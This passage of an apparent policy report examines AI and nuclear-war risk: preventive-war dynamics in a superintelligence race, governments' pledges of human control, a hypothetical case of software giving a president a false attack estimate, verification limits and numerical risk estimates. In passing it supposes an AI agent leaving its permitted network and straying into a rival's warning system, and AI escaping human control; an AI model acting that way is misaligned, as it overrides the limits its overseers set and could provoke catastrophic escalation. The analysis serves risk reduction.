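A small lead might not be enough for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier technologies suggesting that armed forces are slow to turn inventions into military power. A drone designed by a superintelligence would still need factories, materials and trained crews. Rivals can also steal a finished model, because AI companies' security is not good enough to keep out the best state hackers. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that either country would get far enough ahead, as the United States and China are probably only months apart.

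Hendrycks and Khoja answer that self-improving AI could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that such rapid progress would also make it easier to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would dominate the others. That is a good reason not to race, but it would do little to reassure a rival, which would have as much reason to stop a project that might lose control of its AI as one that might use AI to conquer it.

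The threat of nuclear retaliation may be a state's best protection against domination by a rival with superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear weapons, partly because states can keep their command systems off outside networks. It also argues that China would probably have time to notice and respond if superintelligence takes months or years to develop. China could use that time to hide its missiles better or to prepare an attack.

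If a state that loses the AI race can still retaliate, it can threaten to destroy any country that tries to conquer it, so it has much less reason to start a war beforehand. But its leaders might not believe they could still retaliate. They might also fear an economic or political defeat that nuclear weapons cannot prevent, although the Soviet collapse suggests that leaders may accept even a very large defeat of that kind without starting a nuclear war.

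### Making second place survivable

Some RAND researchers would rather limit the harm from losing the AI race than threaten the winner. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to prepare defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI produces. They took the idea from Cold War nuclear forces that were built to survive an attack.

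This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected American project would cause panic abroad, and Beijing might well see it as preparation for domination. Protecting power grids, nuclear command and other possible targets of a rival's AI would be less provocative than protecting the AI project itself. Protecting these targets would also lower *r* in the condition for a preventive attack, because a country that expects to survive its rival winning the race has less reason to fear that outcome.

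## Do promises of human control solve the problem?

Governments have responded to the danger of AI in nuclear command mainly by promising that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Most of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made this promise in some form. But the promises differ in scope, and few cover the information a leader would base that decision on.

### What governments have promised

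The United States has made the widest commitment. In its nuclear posture review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Taken literally, "informing" covers the satellite crew, the intelligence analyst and the officer who drafts the options. The United States, Britain and France had used almost the same words that summer in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Su and colleagues note that no state has fully spelled out which actions it means.

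In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not over warning, intelligence or planning. A year later, China's white paper returned to broader wording about keeping weapons systems under human control. That wording could include conventional weapons, but it is vaguer because it does not mention the decision to use nuclear weapons. China has not withdrawn the Lima statement.

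| Date | Who | What humans are to control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Conference paper |
| October 2022 | United States | The same, for the president's decisions | Policy review |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Summit statement |
| December 2024 | United States | The steps that carry out a president's nuclear order | Policy written into law |
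| November 2025 | China | "Relevant weapons systems" | White paper |
| October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Speech at the UN |
| November 2026 | United States and China | Major military actions | Spoken, by an American account |

Six or seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made such a promise, depending on whether Russia counts. In October 2025 Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea, which left five states. India became the sixth a year later, when its delegate Manish Tewari told a UN committee that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Russia could be counted as the seventh because its doctrine reserves the decision for the president.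 But that rule specifies which person decides, and Russia could let AI write the assessment he acts on without breaking it.

American law adds little to promises of human control. In 2023 members of both parties proposed banning federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass the ban. The defence act of December 2024 made it policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but this policy does not forbid any particular system. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to protect human judgement and skills as the armed forces adopt AI, and neither had passed by late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

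### Talks in 2026

On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The two governments' texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). These aims concern AI in general, and nuclear weapons are at most one part of them.

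Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the Lima statement in one way, because it includes conventional war. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

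TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. A nuclear launch would clearly count as major, but a cyberattack that blinds a warning radar might not, even though it could frighten the other side into a launch.

Russia is not part of the AI dialogue or the Shenzhen understanding. It did join the three-way declaration of 19 November, which promised a dialogue on nuclear risks that could in principle cover AI. The declaration set no time frame, and Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

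### Votes at the United Nations

At the end of 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution urging human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. More than 100 states voted for it, the United States and Russia voted against it, and China did not support it. A vote against the resolution does not necessarily mean that a government wants machines to launch its missiles, since nuclear powers often oppose resolutions about how they run their forces. But the US vote suggests that Washington is more willing to make such promises in its own words than to accept other states' wording.

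Diplomats have argued about what human control means for longest in a separate set of UN talks, which began in 2014 and concern autonomous weapons in general, not nuclear command. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian negotiators removed several safeguards from the draft. A conference in November 2026 then ended with a pledge to keep discussing possible rules for up to two more years. Around 100 countries had backed regulation, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

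Governments have not agreed on what human control should mean. Russia considers any discussion of "meaningful" control, or of degrees of human involvement, inappropriate. Britain thinks the right degree depends on the weapon and the situation. The US Department of Defense prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", partly because nobody can steer most weapons continuously from launch to impact.

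### Control of what?

A government could honestly claim human control over very different kinds of systems. A system with a human in the loop does nothing until a person approves. A system with a human *on* the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person is asleep, confused or too slow, the second system fires, while the first does nothing. A promise that allows the second kind therefore offers very little protection when the weapon is a missile that nobody can recall.

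It is also unclear when the decision begins. A president in a crisis mostly chooses among plans that officers prepared long before. Su and colleagues explain that in the American system, Strategic Command and the regional commands propose, check and select the targets. If an LLM had drafted the plans and dropped the mildest one as ineffective, the president would still make the final choice, but from a list without that option.

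Human control can apply to the launch decision, so that only an authorised person can order a strike. It can also apply to the information behind that decision, so that people understand, and can question, the claims that lead to the order. Nearly all the promises deal with the launch decision, and only the American, British and French wording of 2022 clearly extends to the information.

### A president with a false assessment

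Suppose the United States and Russia have been fighting a conventional war in the Baltic for two weeks. Officers tell the president that software combining satellite pictures, intercepted messages and railway movements puts the chance of a Russian nuclear attack before dawn at 94 per cent. The software has correctly detected that Russia is moving its missile launchers out of their garages, but it wrongly treats this as preparation for an attack. Russia is hiding the launchers because it fears an American attack, and it has not fired any missiles. A general recommends destroying the launchers now with nuclear weapons, and the president agrees.

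The United States could start a nuclear war by mistake while keeping the promise of human control it made in Lima and obeying its own law. The president would prove his identity, the crews would check their codes, and two people would act together at every launch console. No AI would try to fire the weapons or have the authority to.

The president would have had a better chance if he had controlled the information. A 2024 UN report, summarised by Su and colleagues, lists what states think the operator of an autonomous weapon needs. The first item is enough information about what the system can do and the situation it is in. The equivalent for a president would be an officer who could tell him what data the software had received, how often it had been right before, and what else might explain that data.

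The last point would matter most here. Suppose the president had put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent before the call. If Russia would move its launchers in nine cases out of ten before an attack, and in eight out of ten if it was merely afraid, the movement should raise his estimate only to about 11 per cent, not to 94. An officer could explain this in half a minute if somebody had kept the individual facts separate from the score.

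Adding people to the loop may not help if they all rely on the same information. Suppose an analyst, a general and the president would each catch 80 per cent of false assessments. If they check against different information, only one false assessment in 125 gets past all three. If the general and the president see the same screen as the analyst and trust his judgement, one in five does. Automation bias and short deadlines both move the rate closer to one in five. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly argues that it is unclear what meaningful control would be once leaders depend on AI assessments or have to use AI just to keep up.

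Human analysts could have misread the launchers without any software, so human control of the information would not guarantee that the president is correctly informed. Human control of the launch decision is still useful because it rules out a war that software starts without anyone's approval, which is the kind Musk described, and the automated retaliation that a few American strategists have proposed. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and the Baltic example supports both parts of his claim.

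### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. Under New START, an American team could visit a Russian missile base, choose a missile and see how many warheads it carried. Missiles are large, which makes them hard to hide, and building a new one takes months.

Promises of human control are hard to verify in software. A single setting may determine whether a launch program waits for approval, and a technician can change it after the inspectors leave. Engineers could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short number that changes if anybody alters even one character. A match would show that one computer was running the approved version on the day of the visit, but inspectors still wouldn't know what was running on computers they never saw.

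Inspectors could not settle the matter by reading the code either. An expert can follow the rules in a traditional program line by line, but a modern AI system's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Inspectors would have to test the system on many imagined crises and hope that they had thought of the important ones. No nuclear power would let a rival study its command system so closely, because the rival would be looking for ways to break in.

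Even perfect access to the computers would not show inspectors how carefully officers make decisions. Software can record that an officer pressed "approve" after 40 seconds, but not whether he had thought about it. Inspectors could learn more by watching an exercise in which the organisers give the crew a false assessment and see whether anyone objects. A state might allow only one such exercise, and only with a crew it had prepared beforehand.

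Inspections matter more when cheating is more tempting. Leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so a promise to keep humans in control of the launch decision is fairly believable without inspections. A promise to keep AI out of intelligence and planning would be much harder to trust, because breaking it could bring a real military advantage.

### Reviews that a state can do alone

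A government can look for faults in its own system without a rival's agreement. One way is a fail-safe review, an independent, regular examination of everything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States carried out its first between 1990 and 1992, under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out such reviews with AI in mind. It warns that AI may undermine assumptions that earlier reviewers made, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Reviewers could trace one fact, such as the sighting of a launcher outside its garage, from the satellite to the president's briefing, and note every point at which software sorted, summarised or scored it. In the Baltic case, they might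 have discovered in peacetime that the software treated hiding as preparation for attack.

Reviewers would have to repeat the review whenever engineers installed a new model, which can happen several times a year with commercial AI. They would also miss chatbots that staff used without telling anyone. And a review cannot stop a leader who has good information and wants war. But it is probably the most worthwhile of all these measures, because a state benefits from finding its own mistakes whatever its rivals do.

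### Limits on what AI may do

A stricter approach would keep AI out of certain jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than 60 specialists in Washington in February 2026. They distinguished eight uses of AI in nuclear forces, from research and maintenance to directing the weapons. They thought research might be among the less risky uses and that advice on decisions could be extremely risky. The policy options drawn from the meeting include favouring the safer uses and preventing "function creep", in which a tool gradually takes on more sensitive work. For example, software that counts lorries at a missile base is fairly harmless, but after it has done this well for three years, somebody may start using it to judge whether the lorries are a sign of preparations for war.

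A useful limit on AI in early warning would keep the sensors independent. A government could let AI screen the satellite data but keep it out of the radar assessment, so that one faulty model could not make both show the same false attack. In planning, a rule could require staff to mark every option that an AI had drafted and add at least one that it had not. Neither rule would remove the false 94 per cent, but the president would know where it came from and have something to compare it with.

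Such limits get harder to introduce as armed forces come to depend on AI. In March 2026, Strategic Command's current commander said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and made it possible to analyse vast amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Companies could also refuse to let their models take part in launch decisions, an idea raised at the Washington meeting. That would bind only the companies that agreed, and a government could build its own model or buy another.

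### A channel for AI incidents

The new channel between Washington and Beijing could help if an American AI agent strayed into a Chinese warning network, because a call within minutes might persuade Beijing that no attack had begun. But public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

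A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific. Each country promised to tell the other at once if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China could make a similar agreement for AI. For example, each could promise to report any AI agent that had left its permitted network, even if it had done no damage. Routine reports in peacetime would help make a report in a crisis believable. If the first report came during a war, Chinese officers might well think it was a trick.

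The channel would not help the president in the Baltic example, because Russia is not part of it and he doesn't know that an AI has made a mistake.

### More time

Waiting a day could have saved him, because the Russian launchers would have stayed hidden in the forest and the prediction of an attack before dawn would have proved false. One participant in the Washington meeting argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels gives governments time to show restraint. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, by contrast, treats the adoption of AI as a race.

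Dropping launch on warning would put the roughly 400 American silo-based missiles at risk in a real attack, but it would give a president more time and protect him against false reports of missiles in flight. It would not protect him against a false report that the enemy is *about* to attack, because he would then be tempted to strike first. To guard against that, he would need a policy of using nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. China and India already promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and India said in October 2026 that it was ready to turn its promise into a multilateral legal arrangement. Many American allies would object to an American promise, because they count on the threat of American first use to deter a conventional invasion.

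Slower forces are also easier to check than software. An inspector can see that a warhead is in a storeroom and not on a missile, and no hidden software setting can move it back. Since 1998, India has put forward UN resolutions that call for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. Critics usually object that in a crisis states would rush to put the warheads back, and each might mistake the other's rush for preparation to attack. A longer delay makes a sudden mistake less likely but leaves more time for states to race to rearm, so it works best for states whose stored weapons would survive a surprise attack.

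### The Rome declaration

In July 2026, Nobel laureates, AI researchers and nuclear experts met near Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war. In a declaration, they called on governments to act now, with help from AI developers, to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball, who spoke at the meeting, later proposed steps that he thinks would make the nuclear-armed states safer. He would begin with a formal, ideally binding commitment by the main nuclear powers to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants them to move away from prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

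A binding commitment on the launch decision would add Russia's signature and make it more embarrassing for any of the three governments to abandon the policy, but it would do little about false information. The steps on retaliation and first use would do more, but governments have refused them for decades for reasons unrelated to AI.

Kimball's most technical proposal is talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Targeting software might, for instance, keep a suspected nuclear command post off its target list until a senior officer had reviewed the case. That could prevent some of the accidental strikes on nuclear forces that might turn a conventional war nuclear. But a firebreak would protect only the sites that the software recognises as possibly nuclear, and it could fail like any other software.

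### Could restrictions make things worse?

Some restrictions would remove useful protection. A complete ban on AI in early warning could forbid software that would probably have caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If AI caused one false alarm every ten years but exposed two that people would have believed, removing it would leave crews with one more false alarm per decade. The specialists in Washington also saw possible benefits in using AI to find weaknesses in networks and to help verify treaties. A sensible rule would depend on what the software does and how it performs in tests. Such a rule is harder to negotiate than a ban, and peacetime tests cannot show how the software would perform in a crisis.

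Restrictions could also end up binding only the United States. If the Pentagon secretly broke a promise about AI in planning, a journalist, a member of Congress or an unhappy engineer might well expose it. Russian and Chinese officials run much less risk of being exposed in this way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their enemies, though he also supports clear limits on what machines may decide. On the day he announced the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead".

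The worry that limiting AI puts a country at a disadvantage is justified in conventional war. An air force that spent an hour checking every target while its enemy spent a minute could lose, and a nuclear power that was losing might turn to its nuclear weapons. Such limits need to be mutual, and so far nobody knows how to verify them. The worry is much weaker for warning systems and advice to leaders. If the United States keeps an unreliable model out of the president's briefing, it is less likely to start a war by mistake, whether or not Russia does the same, and it loses only faster advice that it could not rely on.

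## Can the added risk be put into a number?

Governments could choose among such limits more sensibly if they knew how much each would lower the risk of nuclear war. Researchers have estimated the overall risk several times, through expert surveys and models. But no published survey or model seems to isolate the total effect of AI, so any figure for the added risk is largely a guess.

### What forecasters expect

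*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists. It covered 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 "superforecasters", people who had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in earlier forecasting contests. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent among a sample of 401 members of the American public.

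A quarter of the experts put the chance at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5 per cent or more. Their figures cover the whole world, including wars between India and Pakistan or in Korea. When asked which conflict was most likely to be the cause, they typically gave a 20 to 25 per cent chance to Russia and NATO and 10 to 15 per cent to China and the United States. Medians can't be combined exactly, but these figures suggest a chance of perhaps 1.5 to 2 per cent by 2045 for the three great powers.

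It isn't obvious which group to believe. Superforecasters have mostly proved their skill on questions settled within six months, not 20 years. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but people who already worry about nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it. Very few participants came from Russia or China, and the survey was only in English.

### The one question about AI

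Williams and colleagues also asked about six policies, one of which concerned AI. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems (NC3) and agree not to use high-risk AI there for the time being. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20 per cent, the same as fail-safe reviews would. The median superforecaster expected a cut of 7 per cent.

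These figures measure the effect of a policy rather than the effect of AI. A participant who thought no government would install high-risk AI would expect the policy to achieve little, even if they thought such AI was very dangerous. The question also left out AI's role in conventional war, the search for submarines and the race for superintelligence, as well as any benefit from the AI that the policy would permit. None of the participants thought the policy would increase the risk.

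Participants expected political events to matter more. The median expert put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent, and estimated that an invasion would make a catastrophe 2.3 times as likely. By contrast, the median participant would not change the forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect.

### How a fault tree works

Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents that have rarely or never happened, such as certain failures at nuclear power stations. They start with the accident and work backwards through the events that could cause it. If several events must all happen, they multiply the probabilities. If any one of them would be enough, they add the probabilities, provided the events are rare and do not overlap.

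A very small tree for a launch after a false alarm has three steps: a serious false alarm occurs during a crisis, the leader believes it, and the leader decides to launch. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Alarms per year | Chance that the leader believes one | Chance that belief leads to a launch | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 1% | 10% | 0.05% |
| AI halves the alarms | 0.25 | 1% | 10% | 0.025% |
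| AI halves the alarms but trebles belief | 0.25 | 3% | 10% | 0.075% |
| The same, but the leader also has more time and launches half as often | 0.25 | 3% | 5% | 0.0375% |

In the third row, a more accurate system raises the risk by half. The risk rises whenever the crew's belief in each alarm grows by a larger factor than the number of alarms shrinks. Some extra belief would be reasonable, because an alarm from a system that makes fewer mistakes is better evidence of an attack. But nobody has measured how much more readily a missile-warning crew would believe an AI, so the trebling of belief in this row is only a possibility.

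A government might knowingly accept the risk in the third row if the software also made it surer of recognising a real attack. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) quotes an account of how Kennedy's advisers differed during the Cuban missile crisis. The hawks favoured whatever was most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted to keep the risk of nuclear war as low as possible. People who differ in this way could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to install the software.

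### A model of war by false alarm

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a much larger tree to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed the other had attacked. The paper calls this inadvertent war, but it belongs with accidental nuclear war because it starts from a false alarm.

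They took the rate of alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983. They assumed that the chance of a crisis as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis was most likely 2 per cent each year, and that such a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. Many of the inputs were uncertain, so they gave those a range of values and had a computer try 10,000 combinations.

The median result was a risk of 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent. Nine-tenths of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent, a 350-fold range. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times lowers the median to 0.3 per cent. Under the assumptions about crises, the two countries spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in crisis, but those hours account for about half of the mean risk.

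The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a president to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Boris Yeltsin did not launch. They used a standard formula for events that have never happened, which treats every probability from zero to one as equally likely before counting the cases. After one case without a launch, the formula gives an average launch probability of one in three, which reflects the lack of data more than how presidents behave.

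One part of the model shows how AI could help. Let *w* be the minutes a leader has to decide and *y* the average number of minutes that officers need to expose a false alarm. The chance that the alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is

*e*^(−*w*/*y*),

where *e* is about 2.718. With ten minutes to decide and an average of three to expose the error, 3.6 per cent of false alarms would outlast the deadline. If AI halved the average to a minute and a half, only 0.13 per cent would. But if faster enemy missiles also halved the time to decide, the figure would return to 3.6 per cent. Barrett and colleagues assumed this formula for mathematical reasons and had little data to check it against.

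Halving the number of false alarms in the model cuts the risk by less than half. This is because the model estimates how cautious officers are from the number of alarms they have dismissed, so fewer alarms provide less evidence of their caution. The result doesn't show that people trust a more accurate system too much.

### Why the estimates differ

Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys, two of which appear in this table. The last two rows come from their own question about a nuclear explosion caused by a country wrongly believing it was under attack.

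| Who made the estimate | Event | Estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere | 20% in ten years | 2.2% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% a year | 0.9% |
| 12 experts on catastrophic risks, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | 3.4% by 2050 | 0.12% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
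| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
| The same experts | Nuclear explosion after a mistaken warning | 1.3% by 2030 | 0.2% |
| The same superforecasters | Nuclear explosion after a mistaken warning | 0.1% by 2030 | 0.02% |

The model's figure for one kind of war between two countries is about four times the experts' figure for mistaken warnings anywhere in the world, and about 50 times the superforecasters' figure. The model's figure is probably too high, because it relies on the one-in-three launch probability and on alarm rates from the Cold War, and Barrett and colleagues say that some of their methods tend to overestimate. But they also warn that the model leaves out many ways things could go wrong, and they advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular values.

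*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* concludes that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. It adds that researchers often don't know whether a proposed measure would raise or lower the risk. It is also unclear whether many military uses of AI would raise or lower it.

### What the record since 1945 cannot settle

The absence of nuclear war so far rules out only a high yearly risk. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a war caused by a false alarm rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk of such a war above about 8 per cent. A new technology has a far shorter record. If a country had used AI in its warning system for three years without a war, the same calculation would rule out only a yearly risk above 63 per cent. Showing that AI had not doubled a risk of 0.25 per cent a year would take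 about 600 years without a war, and engineers would replace the software many times in that period.

Survivorship bias also affects estimates based on the historical record. If a nuclear war had ended civilisation in 1983, nobody would now be studying that record, so anyone who does study it will find that no such war has happened, whether the risk was tiny or large. This matters less for a war that killed 10 million people, because many historians would survive to record it.

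Near misses are more common than wars, but people don't agree on what counts as one. The lists that Williams and colleagues cite range from three cases to 24 over roughly the same decades. Each case is also ambiguous, because it shows both that a warning system failed and that somebody caught the failure. Governments keep many of the facts secret. NORAD, the American warning centre, has not published its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so outsiders can't tell whether newer software has made false alarms rarer.

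### Why the routes cannot simply be added

Adding together separate estimates of the risk from false alarms, from conventional strikes on nuclear forces and from deliberate limited use would overstate the total risk of nuclear war. All three are most likely in a crisis, and a crisis that could lead to nuclear war in more than one of these ways would be counted more than once.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a grave crisis each year, and that each of the three routes, taken alone, would turn 30 per cent of such crises into nuclear war. Adding the three risks together gives 1.8 per cent a year. If the routes are independent once a crisis has begun, the true figure is 1.3 per cent, because the sum counts crises that would lead to war by more than one route more than once. If all three routes would cause war in the same crises, the figure is 0.6 per cent.

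Adding up AI's separate effects can also make the risk look too small. If AI doubled the number of crises, perhaps through collisions between drones, and also doubled the chance that each one led to nuclear war, the risk would be four times as high. Adding the two increases would give a risk only three times as high. Reductions multiply too, so halving both would cut the risk to a quarter.

### Testing the software together with its users

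Better data could replace some of the guesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a standard method for assessing the risks of AI in American NC3 and in the care of warheads. Pentagon policy officials, Strategic Command, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration would write it. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office would put it into practice. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal's upkeep and modernisation.

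Testers would measure how often a model presents made-up information as fact, using data similar to what it would handle in service. They would attack the system in known ways and watch how the software and its operators responded. They would have operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, to see how readily they defer to it. Much of the data would be secret, so outsiders could not easily check the results.

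Writing realistic tests would require people from two fields that know little about each other. At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in February 2026, participants said policymakers often understand AI models too poorly to write precise rules, while AI developers often know too little about nuclear crises to foresee how their systems would behave in one. The policy options from the meeting include a programme to test how people and AI perform together and a system for reporting incidents. These reports would help engineers estimate how often alarms occur and how long officers take to explain them.

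The hardest number to obtain would be the chance that a crew believes a false alarm. To have a good chance of telling a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent chance, testers would need about 770 simulated false alarms with the software and as many without it. They would have to use many crews and mix in simulated attacks, because a crew that has sat through 20 false alarms will expect the next one to be false too. Even then, the crews would know that no real missiles would be launched.

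The framework could not produce a reliable figure for the yearly risk of war, because no test could show how often crises will occur or what a president would do in one. But it might show whether a particular system makes false alarms more or less dangerous, as long as the system does not also change the frequency of crises or the president's decisions. If crews using it had half as many false alarms but were three times as likely to believe each one, Strategic Command would know that the system had raised the risk by half, even without knowing whether the risk had gone from 0.05 to 0.075 per cent a year or from 0.5 to 0.75.
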